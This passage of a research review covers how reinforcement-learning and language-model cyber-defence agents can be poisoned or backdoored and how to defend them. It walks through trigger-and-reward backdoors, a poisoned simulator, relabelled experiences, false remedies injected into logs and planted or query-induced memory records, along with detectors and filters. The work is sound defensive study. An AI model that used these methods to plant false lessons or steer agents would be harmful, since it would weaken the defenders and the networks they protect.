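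This defence makes training much slower because the defender has to test all 100 nodes for every experience, whereas the attacker considers only ten in the strongest attack. Han and colleagues suggested checking only the nodes whose readings matter most, but did not test this. Losing the server in up to three runs out of ten would also be unacceptable on most real networks.

Inversion has another weakness, which matters more for an agent that has been in service for some time. The defender judges each reading by whether it supports the action the agent currently prefers. If the agent has already learned to prefer the wrong action, inversion will tend to reverse true readings that count against that action. It may therefore help protect a sound agent, but it isn't a way to repair a poisoned one.

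### Misleading the agent with ordinary activity

In both studies the attacker changed the readings themselves. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (*Network Defense is Not a Game*, 2021) argue that this is unrealistic for a network, because encryption and similar measures can stop an attacker from tampering with traffic and logs. They think an intruder is more likely to act on the network in ways that produce accurate but misleading readings, or to interfere with the defender's actions.

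Their evidence is an experiment they had reported earlier in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021). It used FARLAND, a training environment developed by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and the US National Security Agency. On a network of ten nodes, an intruder tried to steal a sensitive file. The agent could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network, and it earned more reward for trapping the intruder than for isolating it. The agent had to work out who was misbehaving from counts of file transfers, web requests, logins, scans and various failures, since it received no direct indicator of which machines were compromised.

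The agent did well against an intruder with known methods under the best of the settings tried. Its average reward approached the maximum of 1 as it learned to let the intruder steal a fake file from a decoy network. The experimenters then trained an agent with the same algorithm and network against an intruder that also took actions resembling those of ordinary users. This intruder stole the real file most of the time, and the agent never learned a suitable policy. The results appear only as charts, without exact figures.

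This attacker needed far less access than the one in the Han studies. It had to control some machines on the network, with enough privileges to start ordinary-looking transfers or to replace programs so that other users' operations failed, but it didn't need to touch the logs, the rewards or the model. It also didn't search for the most misleading activity possible. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* outlines such a search but leaves its full investigation to future work. The attacker would first calculate which observation would bias the agent most, then infer which actions on the network would probably produce it.

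The experiment is weaker evidence that the agent learned false lessons than that its task became harder. An intruder who resembles ordinary users is harder to detect, so an agent might fail to learn a good policy against it even if nobody was trying to influence its learning. A test of poisoning would run the trained agent against the original, undisguised intruder and compare its performance with that of an agent trained only on that intruder. Neither publication reports this comparison.

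The objection to falsified readings is also only partly right. Encryption protects a log entry as it travels from a machine to the agent, but an intruder who controls the machine can interfere before the entry exists. The false negatives in the restricted version of the 2018 attack came from machines that the intruder already controlled. An intruder can also produce false positives by staging alarming events. The attack's precision is still unrealistic, because a real intruder could sometimes create the two readings that would do the most harm, but could hardly do so after every action the agent takes.

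### A contest between two learning agents

In the studies described so far, the designers wrote the intruder's strategy for spreading or stealing. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*, Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023) let both sides learn. Their network again had 32 hosts and 48 visible links, and the attacker had to capture a critical server. One side used DDQN and the other used NEC2DQN, which at first relies on a memory of past experiences, so that it can repeat a successful move at once, and later switches to a Q-network to make its decisions.

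The poisoning was an adapted version of the 2018 attack on readings, and the attacker had full access to the defender's model and experiences. For each pairing, Borchjes and colleagues played ten games at each of three lengths, first without poisoning and then with it. The defender won the following number of games out of ten:

| Maximum turns per game | NEC2DQN defender, not poisoned | NEC2DQN defender, poisoned | DDQN defender, not poisoned | DDQN defender, poisoned |
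|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Borchjes and colleagues conclude that DDQN is the more vulnerable of the two. The results lean that way, but the win counts are very small. The largest change is a drop from five wins to one, and if poisoning had no effect, six wins spread over twenty games would still split that unevenly against the poisoned defender about 7 per cent of the time. The two defenders also faced different opponents, because each played against the other algorithm, so the difference may partly reflect NEC2DQN's strength as an attacker. The turn counts for the ten shortest poisoned games are identical in both pairings, which is almost certainly a copying error, though the longer games do not have this problem.

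The study is still relevant here because the poisoning took place during a live contest. Borchjes and colleagues see an advantage in learning during a contest, since longer contests produce more training data and the agent could learn without being taken offline. But an attacker who prolongs a contest also has more opportunities to influence what the agent learns.

### Random errors and chosen errors

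Nyberg and Johnson (2023), in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, found that learning agents could cope to some extent with faulty alerts when the faults were random. Their simulated intruder worked through an attack graph, a map of the steps that lead to each target. The defender could block steps but was penalised for every block it kept in place. The intrusion detector raised false alerts at one fixed rate and missed real compromises at another.

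Nyberg and Johnson trained a separate agent for each of 15 combinations of the two rates and tested it at the same rates. The agents scored −50 on average, compared with −73 for a simple rule that blocks a step as soon as an alert appears behind it, and −72 for random actions. The agents coped particularly well with missed alerts, which quickly made the simple rule ineffective. They kept the intruder's captures low even when the alerts carried no information, such as when the detector reported every step as compromised. An agent can do this by learning a fixed routine, because the graph and the intruder's strategy stay the same from one game to the next. In a separate test with larger graphs, the simple rule did better than the trained agents on every graph of more than 20 steps.

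An agent that trains on random detection errors can learn how far to trust each alert, because the error rate is stable. In the Han studies, the detector randomly missed one compromise in ten, or an average of one when ten nodes were compromised, and the agents still learned the best policy. In the follow-up, a detection rate as low as 75 per cent made no obvious difference. The attacker also hid only one compromised node per step and added one false positive, but it chose which nodes to use, and this ruined the policy.

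A capable intruder can exploit gaps in detection without falsifying anything. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tests several defenders with random false and missed alerts at a rate of 1 per cent, against scripted intruders and one trained with reinforcement learning. All the defenders did significantly worse against the trained intruder, which favoured a shorter route with fewer observable steps. This was evasion because the defenders were not learning during the tests. If they had been, that route would also have given them little to learn from.

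### From training runs to an agent in service

A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026, on CybORG, the CAGE challenges or real networks, that poisoned a defence agent while it was learning in service. Recent work concentrates on stronger attackers. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to plan attacks on defenders that had finished learning, and lowered the returns of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628 per cent. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) is more relevant because it compares baseline defenders with adapted ones. But its attackers learned to reach their objective against the baseline defenders, so their training did not reward them for influencing how a defender adapts.

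The older experiments therefore have to substitute for the missing ones, but they differ from real deployment in several ways, most importantly in timing. Han and colleagues poisoned agents during their initial training, when an agent has no settled policy to overturn. An agent with five years of sound experience might be harder to mislead, but that depends on how quickly it forgets. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the earlier Q-learning example, 22 updates to a value reduce the weight of everything before them to less than a tenth, however long the agent has been in use. An agent that keeps old experiences and continues to train on them would change more slowly, like Kloft and Laskov's detector, which averages over all past data.

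Initial training also gives the attacker unlimited attempts. Each episode restarts from the same position, so the intruder can take the server thousands of times while the agent keeps learning. On a real network, an intruder who can already take the server has little reason to poison the agent. Poisoning makes sense for an intruder who cannot yet take the server, or who wants to return later unnoticed, and who would have to avoid discovery in the meantime. None of these experiments penalises the attacker for being noticed. However, an agent in service tries few random actions, so any false lesson it learns may last longer than it would in training.

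The networks in these experiments are small, and the agents' readings of them are crude. In the Han studies and in Borchjes and colleagues' games, a node is either compromised or not, so one false reading makes a safe node look fully compromised. A real agent may receive degrees of suspicion from several sensors, and one false signal among many might matter less but also be easier to produce without attracting attention. Crude readings are still common in research. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses a version of CAGE 2 in which the agent sees the whole network as 52 bits, four per host. The FARLAND experiment used more realistic readings, which included counts of events, but its network had only ten nodes.

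It is also unclear how much of the damage in the Han studies came from what the agents had learned. Neither paper states whether the attacker was still falsifying the readings when Han and colleagues counted the preserved nodes. If so, the counts combine the effect of a worse policy with the effect of false readings at the time. Only the damage to the policy would remain after the operator had removed the intruder and repaired the sensors, and only that damage would call for a rollback or retraining.

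The attacks in these studies made the agents worse at their ordinary work. An agent that used to preserve 21 nodes and now preserves three would fail almost any routine test, so its operators would have a good chance of discovering the problem before they relied on it. An attacker who wanted the poisoning to go undetected in such a test would have to leave the agent's normal performance intact.

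## False lessons that stay hidden until a trigger appears

A *backdoor* is a false lesson that changes the agent's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. The trigger can be a patch of pixels in a video game or a pattern of traffic on a network. Without the trigger, the agent performs about as well as an unpoisoned one, so a test on ordinary cases will probably miss the backdoor.

The attacker therefore has two aims, which *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) expresses as formulas. Let π be the policy the agent would have learned without the attack and π⁺ the policy it learned under attack. Let s be an ordinary observation, δ(s) the same observation with the trigger added, and a⁺ the action the attacker wants.

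Success: maximise the average over s of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))

Stealth: minimise the average over s of |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)|

The first quantity is the probability that the agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger. In the second, V is the expected return from s onwards in the untampered environment, so the difference is zero if the poisoned agent does exactly as well as a clean one. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) adds the condition that a clean agent should do about as well with the trigger as without it. This excludes triggers that would confuse any agent, which would be evasion.

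### Pairing a trigger with a reward

Kiourti and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games, using a three-by-three-pixel patch in a corner of the screen as the trigger. At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds the patch to a frame and changes the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it takes any other. The penalty is needed because, if every action in a patched frame earned +1, the agent would learn that patched frames are good to be in, but not to prefer the target action. In a stronger version, the attacker also chooses the agent's actions in those frames and picks the target action half the time, so that the agent often experiences both outcomes.

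The attacker changed as few as 20,000 of 80 million frames, or 0.025 per cent, and the agents then took the target action in 99 to 100 per cent of patched frames. In the game Breakout, with the patch present, an agent poisoned by the stronger attack lost a life after an average of 24 frames, compared with 723 for a clean agent. Without the patch, the poisoned agent averaged 660 frames and the clean agent 613. So few changes are probably enough because ordinary frames never contain the patch, so no clean experience contradicts what the agent has learned about it.

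### Keeping the rewards plausible

A fixed bonus cannot always outweigh the consequences of a bad action. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) illustrates this with a task that offers two actions. One ends the episode with no reward. The other earns nothing at first and then 1 at every later step, which is worth 9 with a discount factor of 0.9. An attacker who wants the agent to end the episode when the trigger appears might set the reward to 1 for doing so and −1 for the alternative. The agent would then compare 1 with −1 + 9 = 8 and still make the right choice. To change that choice with rewards of equal size, the attacker would need to set them above 4.5 for ending the episode and below −4.5 for the alternative.

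The SleeperNets attack gets around this by cancelling the effect of future rewards. After an episode ends, the attacker estimates from the record what each later state was worth and subtracts that amount from the reward. In the example, the good action now earns −9 immediately and 9 later, a total of 0, while the target action earns 1. A second correction, to the reward of the preceding step, keeps the change from affecting the values of ordinary states.

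The attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time on six tasks, including simulated driving, robot navigation and bitcoin trading. The agents kept at least 96.5 per cent of the normal return on average, though each average covers only three training runs and the runs varied a lot on some tasks. On two tasks, the attacker needed to poison no more than 0.001 per cent of the steps, because it paused the poisoning whenever the trigger already worked every time. However, the attacker must first break into the computer on which the agent trains. A reward of −9 is easy to spot in a task whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the poison.

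Q-Incept, the attack in the inception paper, keeps every reward within the natural range and changes the recorded action instead. The attacker searches the agent's stored experiences for a step where the agent did something useful, adds the trigger to the observation, and relabels the action as the target action. In the two-action example, the record now shows the agent ending the episode and then collecting the 9. With a bonus of 1, the target action appears to be worth 10, compared with 9 for the action the agent actually took.

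Rathbun and colleagues tried Q-Incept on CAGE 2, the simulated network from the defence competition, with "do nothing" as the target action. A poisoned record might therefore show an agent doing nothing when the trigger was present and getting the good results of restoring a server. When the trigger appeared in 1 per cent of training steps, the agents did nothing in 93 per cent of triggered states. When it appeared in 0.5 per cent, they did nothing in about 30 per cent. The success rates of TrojDRL and SleeperNets, limited to natural rewards, never exceeded 6 per cent on this network. Without the relabelling, Q-Incept's success rate stayed below 5 per cent.

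This is the most direct evidence that someone can plant a backdoor in a network-defence agent, but it comes from initial training in a simulator, not from learning in service. The trigger was also artificial. The experimenters added one bit to the agent's observation, set to 1 in poisoned states and 0 otherwise, so no ordinary state could be mistaken for a triggered one. A pattern in real traffic would overlap with normal activity and might be harder for the agent to learn.

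### A backdoor built into the simulator

The attacks described so far all change rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Daze, in which the attacker neither changes nor observes them. The attacker publishes a simulator that works normally most of the time but occasionally adds the trigger to a state. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and returns the same state, so the action carries no penalty. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps. The victim's own reward function gives these steps low scores, because random actions are nearly always worse than a trained agent's.

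Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the poisoned simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears, and otherwise acts as the best policy would in a clean simulator. In three standard robot-control tasks, agents trained with the trigger in 1 per cent of steps took the target action more than 92 per cent of the time when it appeared. In four Atari games, putting the trigger in 0.3 per cent of steps was enough to raise that rate to at least 97 per cent. The backdoor also carried over to real robots. One that was trained to cross an intersection without hitting another robot accelerated and crashed when the trigger appeared.

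Daze matters for defence agents because researchers train so many of them in simulators. It also shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor through outcomes alone, although a simulator controls outcomes far more than an intruder does. An intruder can break back into a server after the agent restores it, but cannot replace the agent's next five actions with random ones.

### Vyas's attacks and a detector inside the network

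A doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Vyas (2025), argues that earlier work assumed attackers had too much access, and presents three attacks that need less. TrojanentRL corrupts the rollout buffer, which holds the agent's recent experiences until the next update. An attacker could do this through a public software library, without touching the victim's main code. In InfrectroRL, the attacker edits the parameters of a trained model before its owner deploys it, so the attack needs no training data. InfRLhammer targets a model already in use and relies on Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

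The last two attacks are not strictly poisoning, since the agent learns nothing from false events, and inspecting its training data would not reveal them. Vyas tested the attacks on Atari games and reports that they evaded leading defences while the agents still performed well without the trigger. InfrectroRL worked with every trigger size tried, from 1 to 12 pixels, though strengthening the edited parameters too much damaged ordinary play. Vyas only simulated the Rowhammer attacks and leaves real ones to future work.

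Many existing defences inspect or clean the agent's inputs. One learns what normal observations look like and removes whatever does not fit. In the Q-Incept experiments, this defence cut the attack's success rate to 18 per cent for a simple trigger. The attacker then trained the agent to respond to what was left of the trigger after cleaning, and no setting of the defence both stopped the attack and preserved the agent's performance. Vyas used triggers made of ordinary elements of the environment, which are difficult to filter out because they look normal. A network trigger made of legitimate traffic would be difficult to filter out for the same reason.

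Vyas therefore looked for signs of the trigger inside the agent. In MiniGrid, a simple world of coloured squares, he recorded the activations of the policy network's neurons (the numbers they output) over 10,000 episodes, and compared those produced when the agent saw its goal with those produced when it saw the trigger. Some neurons' activations differed greatly, some slightly and others not at all. His detector, Neural Watchdog, uses simple classifiers to spot these differences as the agent runs. Its best AUC was 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 98 per cent of the time.

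Kiourti and colleagues had less success when they tried to find poisoned examples in the training data by grouping activations. The poisoned frames were too few to form their own group, and even when the researchers raised their share to 10 per cent, they were grouped with clean frames. Monitoring the agent while it runs avoids that problem, but triggers are rare, so false alarms can outnumber real ones. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean observations, an agent that checks its network every five seconds would raise about 170 false alarms a day. Vyas acknowledges that the evaluation covers only MiniGrid and Atari, and lists extending it to network defence as future work.

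In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead watch the agent's output for shifts in how it distributes its choices among the available actions. They report better results than earlier defences against several attacks. The method may be less effective when the target action is to do nothing, since a defence agent on a quiet network does nothing most of the time anyway.

### A traffic pattern as the trigger

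The three-machine network and learning rule from the first section can illustrate how a backdoor might enter an agent that learns in service. When an alert appears on the workstation, the agent can wait or restore the machine. From past intrusions, it has learned values of −0.1 for restoring and −1.99 for waiting. Its input also shows whether the workstation has just sent three requests to the time server within a second, a harmless pattern that is rare in normal traffic. Nothing in its experience has set alerts with this pattern apart, so it starts with the same two values whether or not the pattern is present.

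The attacker makes the workstation send the three requests, then sets off an alert without doing any damage. The agent restores the machine and interrupts someone's work. Suppose the operators penalise the agent by 3 for an unnecessary interruption, on top of the usual 1 for a restoration. The experience is worth −4 + 0.9 × 1 = −3.1, where 1 is the value of a clean network. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of restoring when the pattern is present falls to −0.4 after the first false alarm and about −2.05 after the tenth. Waiting now looks better, so the agent waits. Nothing bad happens, and the value of waiting rises with every repetition. The agent's response to alerts without the pattern stays the same. The attacker can then compromise the workstation, show the pattern, and continue the attack while the agent waits.

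Without the extra penalty, restoring a clean machine is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, exactly what the agent already expects, so it would learn nothing from false alarms alone. It would have to try waiting occasionally to discover that waiting was safe.

The backdoor may also wear off as the attacker uses it. Suppose the value of waiting has risen to 0.5 and the reward correctly reflects the compromise. If the alert and the pattern persist, the agent goes back to restoring after about 14 steps, or 70 seconds if each step takes five seconds. But a quiet intruder may leave too few signs in the telemetry for the value to fall. If the operators stop the agent's learning after it has picked up the false lesson, it will not correct itself.

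An outside attacker could set off the harmless alerts, and one with a foothold on the workstation could also produce the pattern when an interruption carries a high penalty. Neither can set that penalty, however, and adding an input to the agent, relabelling stored actions or rewriting rewards would require access to its software or training system. If the agent receives only a few bits per host, it may be unable to detect the pattern. The false alarms would then make it less likely to restore the machine after any alert, which operators are more likely to notice.

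### How realistic the access is

Much of the research assumes an attacker who already controls part of the training process, but an attacker with that much access to a defender's systems may have easier ways to do harm. The trigger can also be unrealistic. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a real attacker can usually change only part of what an agent observes, and tests a printed trigger on a physical robot under that limit. An intruder on a network faces a similar limit, because readings from machines the intruder can't reach will vary regardless of the trigger.

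An attacker does not always have to break into the defender's own computers, because organisations use other people's simulators, libraries and trained models, and some hire outside companies to do the training. According to *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an adversary with limited access can implant backdoors through legitimate interactions with supplied agents or parts of the environment. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, but warn that an attacker could disguise Daze as the random variation that developers often add to make agents more robust.

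An attacker can also trigger a backdoor without tampering with the agent's observations. *BACKDOORL* (2021) attacks agents that play against each other, using a sequence of moves by the opponent as the trigger. An intruder could similarly use a sequence of ordinary actions on the network. The attacker in that study had full control of training, though, so the study shows how an outsider could activate a backdoor but not how an outsider could plant one.

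When an agent learns in service, an intruder has some influence over both the trigger and the outcome that follows. Kiourti and colleagues warned in 2019 that agents that learn continuously need better protection before anyone deploys them where adversaries can reach the learning process. Nobody yet knows how much influence an intruder would need. On CAGE 2, Q-Incept poisoned 1 per cent of 5 million steps. At five seconds a step, an intruder would have to show the trigger for about 14 minutes a day over more than nine months, which a patient one might manage. But Q-Incept also rewrote the agent's records, and it failed when it didn't relabel the actions. None of these studies tested whether ordinary events on a network could plant a backdoor in a neural-network agent already in service.

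## False lessons in the memory of language-model defenders

When an agent learns from rewards, a false lesson consists of small changes to thousands of weights in a neural network. An agent built on a large language model can learn while the model's weights stay fixed, by keeping written records of past incidents, analysts' notes and procedures for particular alerts. When a new alert arrives, the agent looks up the records that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The model and its records together serve as the agent's policy, so a false record can make the agent defend worse without any retraining.

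Much of the evidence comes from related fields, especially IT operations, where agents diagnose and repair faults instead of responding to intruders. These agents read the same kinds of log as defence agents and can issue many of the same commands. *Empowering AIOps* (2025), for example, describes an assistant for IT staff that searches a database of documentation and written procedures for a Red Hat product.

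### One record, from writing to action

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of poisoning, describes memory with two operations. Let M be the contents of the memory, τ the full history of a session (everything the agent read, did and concluded) and x a new task. Then

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The write operation U runs at the end of session t and may extract facts, link them or merge them with older records. The retrieval operation ρ runs at the start of a session and selects the material cₜ that the model reads alongside the new task.

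Suppose an intruder controls the workstation on the three-machine network and uses it to copy harmless files from the database during the nightly backup. The copying raises an alert. The agent checks the logs, sees that the backup is running, decides that the copying is part of it, and closes the case. It then *writes* a record containing the alert, its reasoning, the decision to wait, and the observation that no harm followed.

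During *storage*, an embedding model turns the description of the incident into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A month later the intruder copies the customer table, again during the backup. During *retrieval*, the system turns the new alert into a vector and finds, say, the five stored vectors closest to it. The old case is one of the five. Closeness usually means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the *action* stage, the model treats the old case as an example of a good decision, so it waits.

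The false record entered the memory when the agent drew a wrong conclusion from accurate telemetry and saved it, without the intruder ever touching the memory. Someone with access to the database could also insert a record directly, and someone who can edit a document that the agent reads could plant a claim there. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an agent reads a malicious document, stores the claim that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights over all databases, and later grants her access because of it. The later session otherwise looks normal, so a check that considers only the current action can easily miss the problem.

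### Instructions hidden in a log

An attacker can also mislead the agent for a single session through the logs it reads. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested this on agents for IT operations. Their attacker, an outsider with no account and no knowledge of the agent, sends malformed requests to a public application, which logs them as errors along with some of their text. That text offers a plausible but false explanation of the errors and a harmful remedy, such as reverting a program to an older version with known security flaws. The errors also trigger the alert that starts the agent's investigation.

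Pasquini and colleagues combined three demonstration applications, two agent designs, two language models and three harmful remedies, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent proposed the attacker's remedy in about 90 per cent of the 180 runs. A second language model judged whether the remedies matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. The attack had its lowest success rate, 82 per cent, on an application that recorded only the web addresses of requests, because encoding those addresses garbled the text.

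Ordinary prompt injections, which contain instructions to drop the current task and do something else, failed every time, even in the setting easiest for the attacker. The agent usually recognised them as hostile or ignored them. The successful texts instead offered a quick way to finish the task the agent already had. These attacks succeeded 84 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96 per cent against GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and the figures may overstate the danger to an agent built on a current one.

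These attacks were one-time injections. Pasquini and colleagues reset the application before every run, so no run could affect the next. In a deployed system, the injected text would stay in the log and could mislead the agent again if it reread that entry. Removing the entry would end the problem as long as the agent had saved nothing from it.

An agent with a memory might well save its diagnosis, however. In these experiments, the agents often supported the attacker's explanation with accurate details they looked up themselves, such as the exact version of the web server. An incident record based on such a diagnosis would look well researched but might contain none of the attacker's text, so a scan for suspicious wording could miss the attacker's conclusion. The experiments did not test whether the attacker's explanation would pass from the log into memory in this way.

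Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which separates data from instructions by removing the outsider's text before the agent reads the log.

1. Before deployment, the defender sends requests containing a unique marker to every public entry point of the application.
2. The defender searches the logs, measurements and request traces for the marker, to find every field that an outsider can fill.
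3. A language model writes a template for each type of entry, identifying those fields.
4. In service, the software replaces whatever is in those fields with a neutral label, such as a numbered user name, and always uses the same label for the same content.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates, and with these in place none of the attacks succeeded. The defence fails if the first step misses an entry point. It also relies on outsiders' text being of little use in diagnosing a fault. That seems true of most faults, but when the cause is an intruder, the text of a malicious request is often the best evidence of which flaw the intruder is exploiting. A defence agent behind such a filter would need another way to examine that evidence. The filter would also not help against the copying during the backup, which misleads through its timing. Pasquini and colleagues expect their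 attack to work on AI-driven security operations centres too, but leave that to future work.

### Planting records that the agent will retrieve

An attacker who wants a lasting effect has to get a record into memory and make the agent retrieve it at the right moment. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) concentrated on retrieval. They assumed the attacker could already add a few records to the memory, and looked for a *trigger*, a short string of words that makes the agent retrieve those records whenever it appears in a query.

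Their search algorithm tries to maximise

D − λS

where D is the average distance between the vectors of queries with the trigger and the clusters of ordinary records, S is how widely the triggered queries are spread, and λ is a weight. A large D and a small S put all triggered queries in a small region of their own. The attacker's records contain the same trigger, so they lie in that region too, and they are the nearest neighbours of any triggered query. An ordinary query lands far away and retrieves ordinary records, which keeps the backdoor hidden in normal use. The algorithm also keeps the trigger readable enough to pass as normal text.

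Chen and colleagues tested three agents, none of which defended a network. They added 20 poisoned records to a driving agent's 23,000, 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000, and 2 to a health-records agent's 700. On average, all the records retrieved were poisoned for 81.2 per cent of triggered queries, while accuracy on ordinary queries fell by less than one percentage point. When only one poisoned record was added, it was retrieved in 62 per cent of cases. Neither filtering out odd-looking queries nor rewording queries stopped the attack.

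The paper's figure of 62.6 per cent for attacks that caused the intended harm is less reliable. In one test with the health-records agent, retrieval succeeded every time and the agent then took the attacker's action in 21.5 per cent of cases, but the harm occurred in 65.6 per cent. Much of that harm must have had other causes, possibly ordinary mistakes, since this agent was right only 38 per cent of the time without any attack. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3, which are now several generations old.

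*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that attacks of this kind are impractical because they require direct access to the memory or to the agent itself. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had already described an attack, MINJA, that needs no direct access to the memory, though the attacker must still be able to use the agent. MINJA consists of ordinary queries to an agent that keeps one memory for all its users.

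Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks ordinary questions about A and adds a false explanation of why the data are now under B's name. The agent repeats this explanation in its reasoning, answers with B's data, and stores both the question and the reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the explanation each time. The agent retrieves its earlier answers as examples and fills in the missing part itself. Eventually, the memory contains records that pair a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B. Because the question is normal, the agent is likely to retrieve the record when a real user asks something similar.

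Dong and colleagues tested this on agents for health records, online shopping and general questions, usually with 15 attack queries among 50 harmless ones. The agents produced the false reasoning in response to 98.2 per cent of the attack queries and later applied it to 76.8 per cent of other users' queries about the same subject. The second rate ranged from an average of 57 per cent on one set of hospital data to 99 per cent on shopping with GPT-4o. The shopping agent stored a record only if the user was satisfied with the result, which gave little protection when the user was the attacker.

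A security team's memory may hold thousands of cases, so 15 false ones would be a much smaller share than in these tests. Dong and colleagues tested the effect of dilution by raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent on one set of hospital data, but stayed above 80 per cent on another set and on shopping data. The difference probably depends on whether the harmless records resemble the victim's query closely enough to take up the few places in the model's input. Ten thousand records about phishing would therefore do little to dilute one false record about database backups. *SMSR* (2026) derives a formal guarantee from the same dilution effect.

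An intruder usually cannot question a company's defence agent, so MINJA doesn't apply directly. But an intruder can cause events that the agent investigates, and the agent's conclusions then take the place of the answers in MINJA. The attacker in *MemoryDojo* is similarly limited, and can change what a tool returns to the agent but not the user's requests, the agent's instructions or the memory software. Even so, the poison can accumulate over later sessions.

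Agents that save only selected information are harder to poison this way, because the false claim has to be among the information they select. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed for such agents. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving more records helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect memory.

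### A harmful rule from a real attack

A defender can learn false lessons even when every incident in its memory really happened. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that monitors for harmful behaviour and writes a new policy after each attack it observes. The attacker carries out a real attack, chosen so that the resulting policy also blocks legitimate work. The defence stores that policy and keeps applying it, which causes a lasting loss of availability.

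Chung and Mok's attack on Autograph worked similarly twenty years earlier, when real scanning activity led the tool to write a signature that blocked an ordinary web page. In both cases, the new rule stops the original attack, so testing it against that attack would reassure the operator. The operator would also have to test the rule against normal activity.

Of the 2026 studies, this one comes closest to testing a poisoned security agent, but the attack targets a defence for language-model agents, not one that isolates machines on a network. None of the experiments described here poisoned a network-defence agent's incident memory and then measured how the agent handled later intrusions.

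### Checks before writing, labels and expiry

The most obvious defence is to stop a false record before the agent writes it. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect the queries that would lead to new records. When they told it exactly what to look for, it caught 261 of 270 attack queries to the health-records agent, but none of the 225 to the other two agents. When they asked it to flag anything potentially risky, it caught some attacks on every agent, but on one set of hospital data it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. Filters that inspect training examples for a neural network face a similar trade-off.

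*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a design that puts new material in an untrusted candidate memory. Software outside the model moves entries to trusted memory only if they are structured and carry little authority, so the design doesn't rely on recognising an attack. A defence agent might then store "copying alert on the workstation, closed, no later complaint", but not "ignore copying during backups". The paper acknowledges that this makes memory less expressive. For a defence agent the loss could be serious, because an analyst's free-form explanation of why an alert was harmless is often the most useful part of the record.

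Provenance labels record where each entry came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing an identifier, a label, a pointer to the full text and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes), because keeping complete copies of everything an agent reads is expensive. An operator who discovers that a sensor was compromised in March can use the labels to find every record that relied on it.

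A record's label has to describe the evidence behind the record as well as who wrote it. The agent itself wrote the record about the backup, so a label that named only the writer would make the record look trustworthy. If a record instead inherits the lowest trust level among its inputs, nearly every incident record gets a low level, because incidents involve data that an intruder may have influenced. The labels are then more useful for tracing and cleaning up bad records than for deciding which records to believe.

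Labels also let an operator see when too much of what the agent has learned comes from one source. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests watching for a single source that accounts for most of the evidence, such as one account responsible for 90 per cent of a tool's reported failures. On the example network, an operator could check how many of the "harmless copying" cases came from the same workstation.

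Expiry limits how long a false record can do harm. Dong and colleagues point out that expiry is weak against an attacker who can choose the time, because the attacker can plant the record just before it is needed. It works better against records that an intruder planted long before using them. Expiry also discards knowledge of rare events. If records expire after 90 days, the agent will have lost its record of last year's audit scan when the auditors return. An operator could renew a record after checking it against new evidence, but should not renew it just because the agent has used it, since a false record that the agent keeps retrieving would then never expire.

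### Limiting what misleading telemetry can cause

Another approach is to restrict the agent's actions so that a false belief has less effect. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) proposes such a design, called C-MADF. It uses two small reinforcement-learning networks, not a language model, but the restrictions could also work for a language-model agent.

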